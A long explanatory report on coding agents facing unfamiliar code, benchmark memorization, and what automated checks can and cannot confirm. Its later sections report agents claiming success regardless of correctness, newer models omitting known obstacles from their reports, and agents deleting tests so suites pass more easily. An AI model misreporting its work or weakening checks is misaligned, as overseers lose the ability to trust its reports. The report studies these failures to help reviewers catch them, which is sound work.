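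A study of Idris, a rare but serious programming language, measured the effects of documentation and testing separately. According to ITPro's *AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training*, Idris has about 2,000 public code repositories, compared with 24 million for Python. Minda Li, a researcher at the University of Southern California, found that GPT-5 solved 39% of a series of Idris exercises. Giving it manuals and reference guides raised the score to about 60%. Li then gave the model each error message from the compiler, the program that translates code into runnable form, and let it try again up to 20 times, which raised the score to 96%.

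One of the aids in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) was a manual that GPT-5 wrote by sorting its own errors into types, explaining why each arises in Idris and describing how to avoid it. The manual helped less than simply returning the error messages. Neither Li nor Bhaskar Krishnamachari, the professor on the project, knew Idris, so they relied on the compiler and the exercises' tests to check the answers.

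### Libraries that change and code that nobody has published

An entirely unfamiliar programming language is an extreme case. Developers more often meet unfamiliar material within a familiar language, such as a library (a package of ready-made code that a program imports). A model may have seen a lot of code that uses a library and still use it incorrectly because the library has since changed.

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that language models had written for fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain. Of these, 84 had at least one library import error. The most common error, with 93 of the 228 instances, was importing something real from the wrong place. For example, GPT-5.2 looked for a tool that reads PDF files in the part of LangChain that used to contain it. Only 28 errors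 involved something that did not exist.

The models wrote these files without running them. An import from the wrong place usually stops a program as soon as it starts, so an agent that ran the code would see most of these errors. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that looks up current documentation, writes the code and checks it automatically. On 300 tasks with five models, it cut library errors by 38.1% to 54.6%. Roughly half the errors remained, although the models were older ones, the newest being GPT-5.

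Evidence about unfamiliar codebases is harder to interpret. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), experienced engineers wrote 100 change requests for projects they knew well. Nobody had published solutions to these requests. The typical request was 148 words long, and the engineer's own solution typically changed 471 lines. Agents worked offline on a copy of the project and could run its tests. Partly correct work earned partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, and the weakest of the seven models scored between 32% and 34%.

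These scores are low compared with the results above, but Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, so the scores can't show how often agents fail on ordinary work in an unfamiliar codebase. The code itself wasn't necessarily unfamiliar either. All but two of the tasks are straightforward additions to public open-source projects, and models may have trained on earlier versions of those projects. The benchmark does rule out the possibility that models remembered the particular change. A similar problem affects one company's finding that AI brought smaller gains in its older repositories, since old code can be hard to change for reasons unrelated to training data.

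### When size and difficulty matter more

One study appears to show agents doing better on obscure projects than on famous ones. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave three models questions about 16 Python projects, ranging from NumPy and pandas to a small tool with 733 GitHub stars. Each question asked which file defines a given function or class. The agents could list folder contents and open files, but had no search tool and did not run any code. An appendix reports 52.0% correct answers for the least popular projects and 24.0% for the most popular.

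A plausible reason for such a result is that an agent can open every file in a project with 30 files but has to guess where to look in a project with thousands, and knowing the project by reputation may lead it to guess too soon. When asked where matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, defines a function called `print_progress`, one agent listed three folders, opened no files and named the library's main file. The function was in a script that supports the project's automated checks. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that popular projects also tend to be larger and more complex, and that their design can't separate popularity from size.

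But the direction of the result is in doubt. The paper's main text gives the same two figures the other way round, with correctness dropping from 52.0% to 24.0% "as popularity falls". The run counts support the main text. Each project accounts for 60 runs under each version of the prompt (10 questions, three models, two repetitions), so the 52.0% comes from 300 runs on five projects and the 24.0% from 420 runs on seven. The paper lists five projects in the most popular group and eight in the least popular. Elkoussy and Perez may therefore have swapped the labels in their appendix, in which case the agents did better on the famous projects. Until someone settles the question, the study is weak evidence in either direction.

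MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research groups Epoch AI and METR, provides better evidence that a program's size can outweigh its familiarity. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that agents had to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code and match the originals' output exactly. Most of the originals are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Every model tested rebuilt the small programs reliably but failed on the largest. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 56% of the tasks, including a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines that it rebuilt in 14 hours. Failed attempts often still passed 90% or more of the tests.

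An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a larger task. If a task has 200 parts and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are right is about 13%. With 10 parts it is about 90%. Familiarity may make the agent more likely to get each part right, but it can still be more likely to complete an unfamiliar task with 10 parts correctly than a familiar one with 200.

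### Familiar problems or checkable ones?

How often a problem appears in the training text may matter less than whether a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning can give a model practice on checkable problems that were missing from its training text. An agent working on a checkable problem for a user can also find out that an attempt has failed and try again.

One example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that emerged from work with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). No training corpus contained a proof, because no one had found one before. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer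 checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People can accept such a proof without reading all 17 million lines. They have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rests on no unproved assumptions, and the program checks the rest. The model's mistakes along the way hardly matter to them, because a faulty proof does not pass. The example is limited evidence about reliability, because it is a single success in which a mathematician guided the approach, and it doesn't show how many similar attempts fail. Not all the methods were new to the model either, since it could have learned a great deal of number theory and Lean code in training.

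The results in unusual languages also show how much checking can help. GPT-5 needed the compiler's messages to get from 60% to 96% in Idris, and GPT-5.4 did well in Brainfuck only when it could test freely and write generators. Sharma and Chopra argue that no company has a commercial reason to train models on esoteric languages. If they are right, GPT-5.4's success can't come from practice in those languages, and more probably comes from practice in testing and debugging in general. This is a guess, because the models' developers don't publish their training data.

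But being able to test their work is not enough for agents to do well on unfamiliar problems. All six of Sharma and colleagues' agents had the same interpreter, hidden tests and 80 problems, yet their scores in Brainfuck ranged from 5.0% to 98.8%. When the best two lost their generators, they could still test their work but solved only about a third of the problems. Even with the same means of checking, familiarity made a large difference to weaker agents and to strong ones that could no longer work in a language they knew.

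The two explanations also overlap, because a model also becomes familiar with problems it practices in reinforcement learning. A reviewer who judges familiarity by what people publish online will therefore underestimate the model on problems that are easy to generate and grade, such as puzzles and small programs.

The predictions from training frequency and from checkability differ most for work that is common but hard to check. Text about product strategy or good writing is plentiful, but no program can grade such work reliably. If only frequency mattered, models should be as dependable there as in ordinary programming. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) instead describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. That fits checkability better, although open-ended work is also harder to score, so the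 size of any gap is uncertain.

An agent tests only the cases it thinks of. In the Brainfuck experiment, programs that passed an agent's own tests often failed the hidden tests on inputs the agent had not considered. Likewise, if an agent misread the company's rule in Task A, its tests would miss the resulting wrong total.

For Task B, how closely the engineers need to check the code depends largely on whether the company can give the agent a way to run the warehouse language. If the company has a simulator for its warehouse screens, a strong agent can probably learn enough of the language by trial and error to write the dozen lines, and the engineers can concentrate on whether it understood the rule about disputed orders. If the code runs only on the warehouse screens, the agent has a manual but no error messages, so the engineers should check every line.

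## How can a reviewer tell whether a problem is familiar to the model?

The engineers on Task B can be fairly sure that the model has never seen their private warehouse language, but most cases are less clear. The companies that train the leading models keep their training corpora secret, so a reviewer can't look up how often a problem appeared. The reviewer has to estimate it from indirect signs, all of which measure something slightly different from familiarity.

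### Counting phrases in an open corpus

A few developers publish their training text, so a reviewer can count how often a problem's wording appears in it. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the corpus behind the RedPajama models, which contains 1.3 trillion tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). They split each test question into overlapping runs of one to five tokens and looked up how often each run occurs in the corpus. Their example question asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on Feb 21, 1848. "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in the corpus and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times. The average of such counts roughly measures how much similar text the model has seen.

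They compared these scores with a small model's answers to three sets of questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions that the model answers from memory. CoQA also gives the model a passage, and the answer is usually a phrase from it. The researchers measured the link with AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

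The counts for the questions scored only about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and showed no measurable link to errors on CoQA. The probability the model gave to the words of its answer predicted errors better. Giving a simple error detector the counts as well as that probability raised its accuracy from 64% to 73% on NQ-Open, where results varied a lot between runs, and by at most two percentage points on the other datasets.

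Corpus counts can mislead in both directions. Very frequent answers were often wrong, because they included stock fragments such as "Q:", which the model sometimes produced in place of an answer. But 44% of the five-token runs in NQ-Open never occur in the corpus, including some as ordinary as "asked king to send him", so a zero count doesn't show that a problem is unfamiliar. High counts for every part of a problem don't show that the combination is familiar, either. "Orders", "total" and "dispute" are all common words, but the garden-tool company's rule about them is unusual.

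Zhang and colleagues matched only exact wording and used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Their result is still a reason to distrust phrase counts as a warning sign, even if a reviewer could get them.

### Popularity, age and whether the code is public

A reviewer without a corpus to search can still guess how much public text about a problem exists. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models from 2024 a set of 112 Python questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. The add-on libraries that the models chose had a median age of about eight years and a median of 6,962 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Models therefore favour popular, old libraries on questions like these, though the questions themselves may have called for well-known tools.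 The researchers did not measure whether the models made fewer mistakes with popular libraries than with obscure ones.

Star counts are also little help when every project under comparison is popular. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) compared two ways of choosing code excerpts for a prompt on SWE-bench Verified and found that one solved more tasks. If memorization explained the gain, it should have been larger for more popular projects. The gain was 9 points for astropy, an astronomy library with about 4,000 stars, and 10 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library with about 60,000. Across all the projects, the correlation between popularity and gain was only 0.12. But Adkins and Trapaidze point out that the benchmark contains only popular public Python projects, so the models may have memorized parts of all of them.

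A problem's age is more useful when you compare it with the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training text. A model can't have seen a bug fix or library function that was first published after the cutoff. An earlier date is weaker evidence, because a public fix may not be in the training data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) acknowledges that models may have learned its public fixes in training, since the fixes are older than the models, although its test set-up stops agents from looking up solutions during a task.

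If a problem is recent, the model can't have memorized it, but the problem may still be familiar. A request for pagination that a developer wrote this morning is one example. A model is also unlikely to have memorized private code, but that code may be full of familiar patterns if it uses a popular framework.

A project's licence is a weaker hint about whether the model has seen its code. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues used public projects under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected developers of commercial models to avoid such code, but could not rule out that it was in the training data.

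### Probing the model's memory

A reviewer can also check what the model can produce about a problem before it has read the relevant code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each bug report into pieces and ordered them from broad to specific. The model first received the task's identifier and a few of the broadest pieces, and the experts then revealed more, round by round. The model could not see the project's code, the human fix or the tests.

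After each round, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. They distinguished three levels of recall: the names of the files or functions to change, the logic of the fix, and lines from the fix or details of its tests. For every model they examined, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and the model could recall more than 18% of the tasks at the most detailed level.

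The 18% is the stronger evidence because guessing the exact lines of a fix is much harder than guessing which file to change. A programmer who knew Django, a popular web framework, might guess the file from a bug report without having seen the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time for benchmark files, but also up to 53% of the time for other files.

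OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated test for familiarity. GPT-5 was given the solution to each task and had 15 turns to try to get details of it from three other models. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the corrected code and the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Because GPT-5 could have revealed parts of the solutions in its questions, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

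OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probe found rarer and milder cases. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, for example because their tests rejected correct solutions.

A reviewer can test whether a model is familiar with a library by switching off the agent's tools, asking the model to write a few lines that use the library, and comparing them with the documentation. If the model doesn't reproduce a solution, that is weak evidence that it hasn't seen one, because a different prompt might have brought it out.

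*Cross-Context Verification* tests for memorization by giving the model the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorized solution will come back the same each time while a newly worked out one will vary. The test can mislead on small problems, where a model may repeat a solution because it is the obvious one. Most programmers, for example, would write the same line to add two numbers.

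### Comparing the output with known solutions

If a public solution exists, a reviewer can measure how much of the agent's code matches it. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, use a measure called 12-gram containment. They take every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the agent's code and calculate the share of those runs that also occur in the original:

containment = (12-token runs in both) ÷ (12-token runs in the agent's code)

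Suppose an agent writes these three lines to pick out one page of orders:

```
start = (page - 1) * size
end = start + size
rows = orders[start:end]
```

If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, the code has 22 tokens and therefore 11 runs of 12. Suppose the original is identical except that its last line has `items` where the agent wrote `orders`, the 17th token. The first five runs end before that token and match the original, while the other six include it and don't. Changing this one name lowers containment to 5 ÷ 11, or about 45%.

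An agent that copies a solution and renames a few things can therefore score low. The score can also be too high, because the measure divides by the length of the agent's own code. A short program copied from a small part of a large project can score near 100%.

Ding and colleagues gave 13 models 186 tasks, each based on a public project. The agent started with a written specification and an empty folder, worked offline, and had to build the whole program. A task counted as solved only if the program passed every hidden test.

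| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | 11.7% to 61.2% | 11% to 33% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks, and its code never matched an original by more than 14%. So a model can do well on these tasks without reproducing much text, and the differences between models probably reflect their training as well as their skill.

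A reviewer relying on star counts would have missed many of the projects that the models reproduced. Only about 19 of the 186 projects had more than 5,211 stars, so at least 11 of the 30 tasks on which Claude Fable 5 passed 50% came from less popular projects.

Reproducing the original code didn't help much either. On tasks with more than 50% reproduction, the success rate was 0.6 points lower than on the rest for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had 25 such tasks, so its 9.6-point difference amounts to two or three tasks. Because the hidden tests were new, the agent's code had to meet the task's specification, and a nearly perfect copy of the original could still fail on one point.

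Raghavendra and colleagues found low overlaps in *SWE Atlas*, but their figures can't be compared directly with containment. They counted the added lines that an agent's solution shared with the human one and divided by all the distinct lines that either had added. When the task was to write tests, successful solutions averaged between 0.08 and 0.11. When the task was to reorganize code without changing its behaviour, the averages were 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Even 0.51 is weak evidence of memorization, because reorganizing code consists largely of moving existing lines, and two programmers who move the same lines will match.

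Neither measure is much use for a company's own new feature, which has no public solution to compare with.

### Changing names and details

You can also alter a problem and see what happens to the answer. Changing the names in the code should make no difference to a programmer who works from its logic. Chen and colleagues tested this by showing agents a disguised version of each SWE-bench Verified project. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the real names before running them, so the code behaved as before. The full disguise also reworded the bug report, reordered the functions and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did.

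| Model | Solved, original | Solved, new names only | Solved, full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 most leaked tasks | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Rewording the bug report alone made almost no difference, so the models relied more on the names in the code than on the wording of the problem. The agents also worked longer when the code had new names. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and arrived at the same fix.

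New names might make code harder to follow, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the model solved just 19 of the 110 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

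Changing a detail of the task, by contrast, should change the answer. A developer could run Task A a second time with the rule reversed, so that disputed orders stay out of the total as well as the list. If the line that computes the total is the same in both versions, the agent has followed the usual pattern and ignored the rule. This method requires a second run, and a pass is evidence only about the detail that changed. But it needs no corpus, public solution or access to the model's internals, so it is the most practical of these methods for private code.

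### Asking the agent how confident it is

The easiest method is to ask the agent whether it expects to succeed. This measures familiarity only indirectly, and agents are poor judges of their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work, with access only to the code, or afterwards, with access to the proposed fix as well.

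| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC of estimates before | AUROC of estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Broken tests may have rejected some correct solutions, given OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points. A team could correct for overconfidence by lowering every estimate, but the bigger problem is that the estimates barely separated successes from failures, as the AUROC figures show. Estimates made before the work were slightly better than those made after it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix makes the model more confident and less attentive to how hard the task is.

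Estimates made partway through were no better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way into the work to 17% three quarters of the way in, but it fell at least as much on tasks Claude later solved as on tasks it failed.

Telling the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. In one case, the model estimated 85% for a one-line fix under the ordinary prompt. With the bug-hunting prompt, it noticed that another part of the code would still drop the new field and estimated 25%, and the fix did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad fixes, so it didn't help tell them apart. For the other two models, estimates dropped more on bad fixes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

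An agent's closing report has the same weakness. In a test with business-management software, *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found that the agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. A wrong field name produced an error message the agent could act on, but a breach of company policy produced none. Breaking the rule about disputed orders would also produce no error message, so an agent that broke it would probably report success just as confidently.

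Better signals may exist inside the model. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained two simple classifiers on the internal numbers that three small open models computed while working on short coding tasks. The better classifier reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities of the words the model produced. Users of commercial models can't read these internal numbers, and the paper doesn't show that the method works for larger models and longer tasks.

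### What memorization means for a checker

A correct answer that the model recalled passes the same tests as one it worked out, and customers who use the orders page won't notice the difference. But how it reached the answer affects how much a reviewer can infer about the model's next answer.

In one Django task in SWE-bench Verified, the tests required a setting with the exact name `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task and mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1. The solution was right, but the same knowledge would not help with a company's private code. Successes like this make an agent look more reliable than it will be on new work.

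Memorization can even make the next answer less likely to be right if the problem has changed slightly, as with the altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used. An agent that has built ten ordinary order lists without a mistake has shown that it can build an eleventh, but not that it will get the total right when disputed orders have to be included in the total and left off the list.

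## Which errors remain on familiar problems, and which do automated checks catch?

An agent that has seen thousands of order lists in training usually writes code that runs and gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. The errors that remain are harder to notice. The agent may follow the usual pattern even where the request differs from it, or solve the problem in a way that the project's developers would not accept. Automated tests catch only some of these errors.

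### Code that passed the tests but that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a public project, judged 296 AI-written changes to three popular Python projects. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Five models wrote the changes as attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI found models have partly memorized.

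The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub much as they would any other pull request. METR did not tell them who or what had written a change, although they could sometimes have guessed. They either accepted each change or asked for corrections and gave the main reason. For its main analysis, METR showed them only changes that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests and assumed they would have rejected the rest. It checked this assumption on 31 failing changes for 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

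Maintainers also reject good work. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks and the maintainers accept its changes on 34%, its corrected acceptance rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate then shrinks from 36 points to 20.

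Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it. METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for how strictly they judge human work. The result was similar when METR counted as mergeable every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way there.

The correction is rough. If the maintainers recognised some of the human changes as ones their projects had already merged, 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest changes, so the pytest figure may reflect that reviewer's standards.

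The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes had poor code quality, meaning they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes left the problem unsolved. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were about quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

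METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR also thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. The models' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but METR considers that trend weak evidence because it depends on which models are included.

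All five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so "about half" is a poor estimate for current agents. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2026. The closest thing is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 public projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any such fault scores zero, and the rest score up to 100% depending on quality. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Since no solution can score above 100%, at least 51.8% of its solutions on the full set must have passed the maintainers' criteria. Stronger models have come out since, and the tasks are deliberately hard, so these scores don't show whether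 the gap that METR measured has closed.

### Typical errors

The most damaging error on a familiar problem is giving the usual answer to an unusual request, as models often did with Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles. In Task A, this error would be a total that leaves out the disputed orders. The code runs, and the line that computes the total looks the way a reviewer expects, so only someone who remembers the company's rule will notice the mistake.

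Models also default to popular libraries. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. The models used NumPy, a numerical library, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. The prompt told them to use some external library, which may have encouraged this, although looser prompts gave similar results. When asked for the first code of new projects in which speed matters, such as a trading platform, the models used Python in 58% of cases, although it is slow for such work, and never used Rust, which suits it better. Asking for a recommendation was little help, because the models often recommended one tool and then used another. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. An unnecessary library doesn't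 make tests fail, but somebody has to update it and watch it for security holes.

Agents can also ignore a project's conventions, and one of Cognition's tasks shows why tests miss this. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The printed text is the same either way, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge.

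The evidence for the common complaint that agents write excess code is weaker than it looks. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful changes by 18 recent models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome. To find out which code was necessary, the researchers removed one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, the tests still passed after the removal of 11% of an agent's code blocks, each tested separately, compared with about 14% of a developer's.

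Tests overlook some code that a project needs, so Goel and colleagues also used a stricter method that compares how the program behaves with and without each block. By that measure, agents did 4.5 points worse than developers. Agents and people therefore seem to leave roughly similar amounts of unnecessary code, though some models leave more than others. The extra code matters because 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error it would otherwise have reported.

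Finally, an agent may report that a job is finished when part of it is missing, and newer models still do this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the increase appeared in two tests, where the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

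An agent's report can be true and still omit a requirement the agent failed to meet. Suppose the agent's copy of a garden-tool company's database lacks the table that records legal disputes. The agent could build the orders list without the rule that depends on that table, then report that the orders page now has working pagination. A developer can make this kind of omission harder by asking the agent to report on each requirement separately, with the command that demonstrates it and the command's output.

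### What a pass establishes

The table lists the main automated checks, roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The last column applies each check to an agent that has finished Task A but shows a total of 110 orders where the company's rule requires 120.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Does it catch the wrong total? |
|---|---|---|
| Build and type checks | The code is well formed and its parts fit together | No, since 110 and 120 are both whole numbers |
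| Package check | Every imported package exists | No |
| Existing tests | The old behaviour that they cover still works | No, since the total is new |
| New test that fails before the change and passes after it | The change produced the behaviour that the test describes | Only if the test's author understood the rule |
| Hidden tests | The code handles cases that the agent could not see | Only if a case includes a disputed order |
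| Randomly generated inputs | The stated properties held for every input tried | Only if a property defines the total correctly |
| Comparison with a trusted version | Both versions agree on the inputs compared | Yes, if someone compares the total with the length of the old list |
| Formal proof | The code meets its written specification for every input | Only if the specification defines the total correctly |

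### Builds, types and packages

A build turns source code into a runnable program and fails if the code is malformed. A type checker confirms that each value is of the kind the surrounding code expects, such as a number rather than text. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an engineer's guide to checking agents' work, puts a successful build at the bottom of its scale, with style checks and scans for known security holes just above it. An agent can run all of these after every edit with very little time or computing power.

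Builds and type checks catch fewer errors in Python than in many other languages. Python needs no separate build, and developers may leave out the type annotations that a checker relies on. Without them, a misspelled name may cause no error until the program runs that line.

A package check looks up every imported package in the public registry or the project's own list. It catches invented names, but in the files Majdoub and colleagues examined, these were much rarer than imports of something real from the wrong place. Running the import catches both errors. Neither check can show that a package is trustworthy, because anyone can publish one under an unused name, including a name that models tend to invent. When an agent adds a package, a developer should check who publishes it and whether the project needs it.

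### Existing tests and the code they don't reach

If a project's existing tests pass, a change has probably not broken anything they cover, but the tests may never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five coding agents on public GitHub projects by running each project's tests on merged pull requests, with and without the agent's own tests, and recording which changed lines ran.

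| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with no changed line run by an existing test | not given | 64.8% |
| Average coverage of pull requests that include tests, without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage of the same pull requests, with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of those pull requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
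| New lines in error-handling blocks that no test runs | 86.0% | 81.0% |

A passing test run on a Python pull request therefore often provides no evidence about the change itself. Error handling is the least tested part in both Python and Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Coverage also overstates how much the tests check. For example, a test that checks only that the orders page loads will run the line that computes the total without checking the result.

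Agents often leave tests out. Of the 4,387 pull requests in which agents changed the program's own code, 49.6% also changed tests. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that the share of pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The July share ranged from 23% for Cursor to 58% for Codex. Some of the difference between agents comes from the work each one receives, since documentation changes rarely need tests.

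Most of the tests that agents wrote added no coverage. In Java, the existing tests often covered all the changed lines already. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests with no gain contained new tests, but those tests ran code other than the changed lines. Among the Java pull requests that showed no gain and were not already fully covered, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Deleting tests makes a test suite easier to pass, so a reviewer should look at deleted tests before trusting a passing result.

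These figures cover merged pull requests in projects that the researchers managed to build, and the Java projects were smaller than usual. They also lack a human comparison. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests, and the agents' changes did not look less thoroughly checked. However, its measure relied partly on a language model's judgement, and it agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time. The low Python coverage may be due as much to the projects as to the agents.

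### New tests, before and after the change

A new test is more convincing if it fails on the old code and passes on the new code, because a test that passes on both can't show that the change did anything. Cognition's benchmark applies this rule automatically by running the agent's tests on the original code and requiring them to fail.

Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few of the logs showed a test failing first and then passing. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that agents claimed would make public software faster. In 17 of 28 merged changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the original code. An ordinary test of the program's output should pass both times, because a speed-up should leave the output unchanged, but such tests gave no evidence of the speed-up. When the researchers ran 30 merged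 changes, 18 delivered the claimed gain, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

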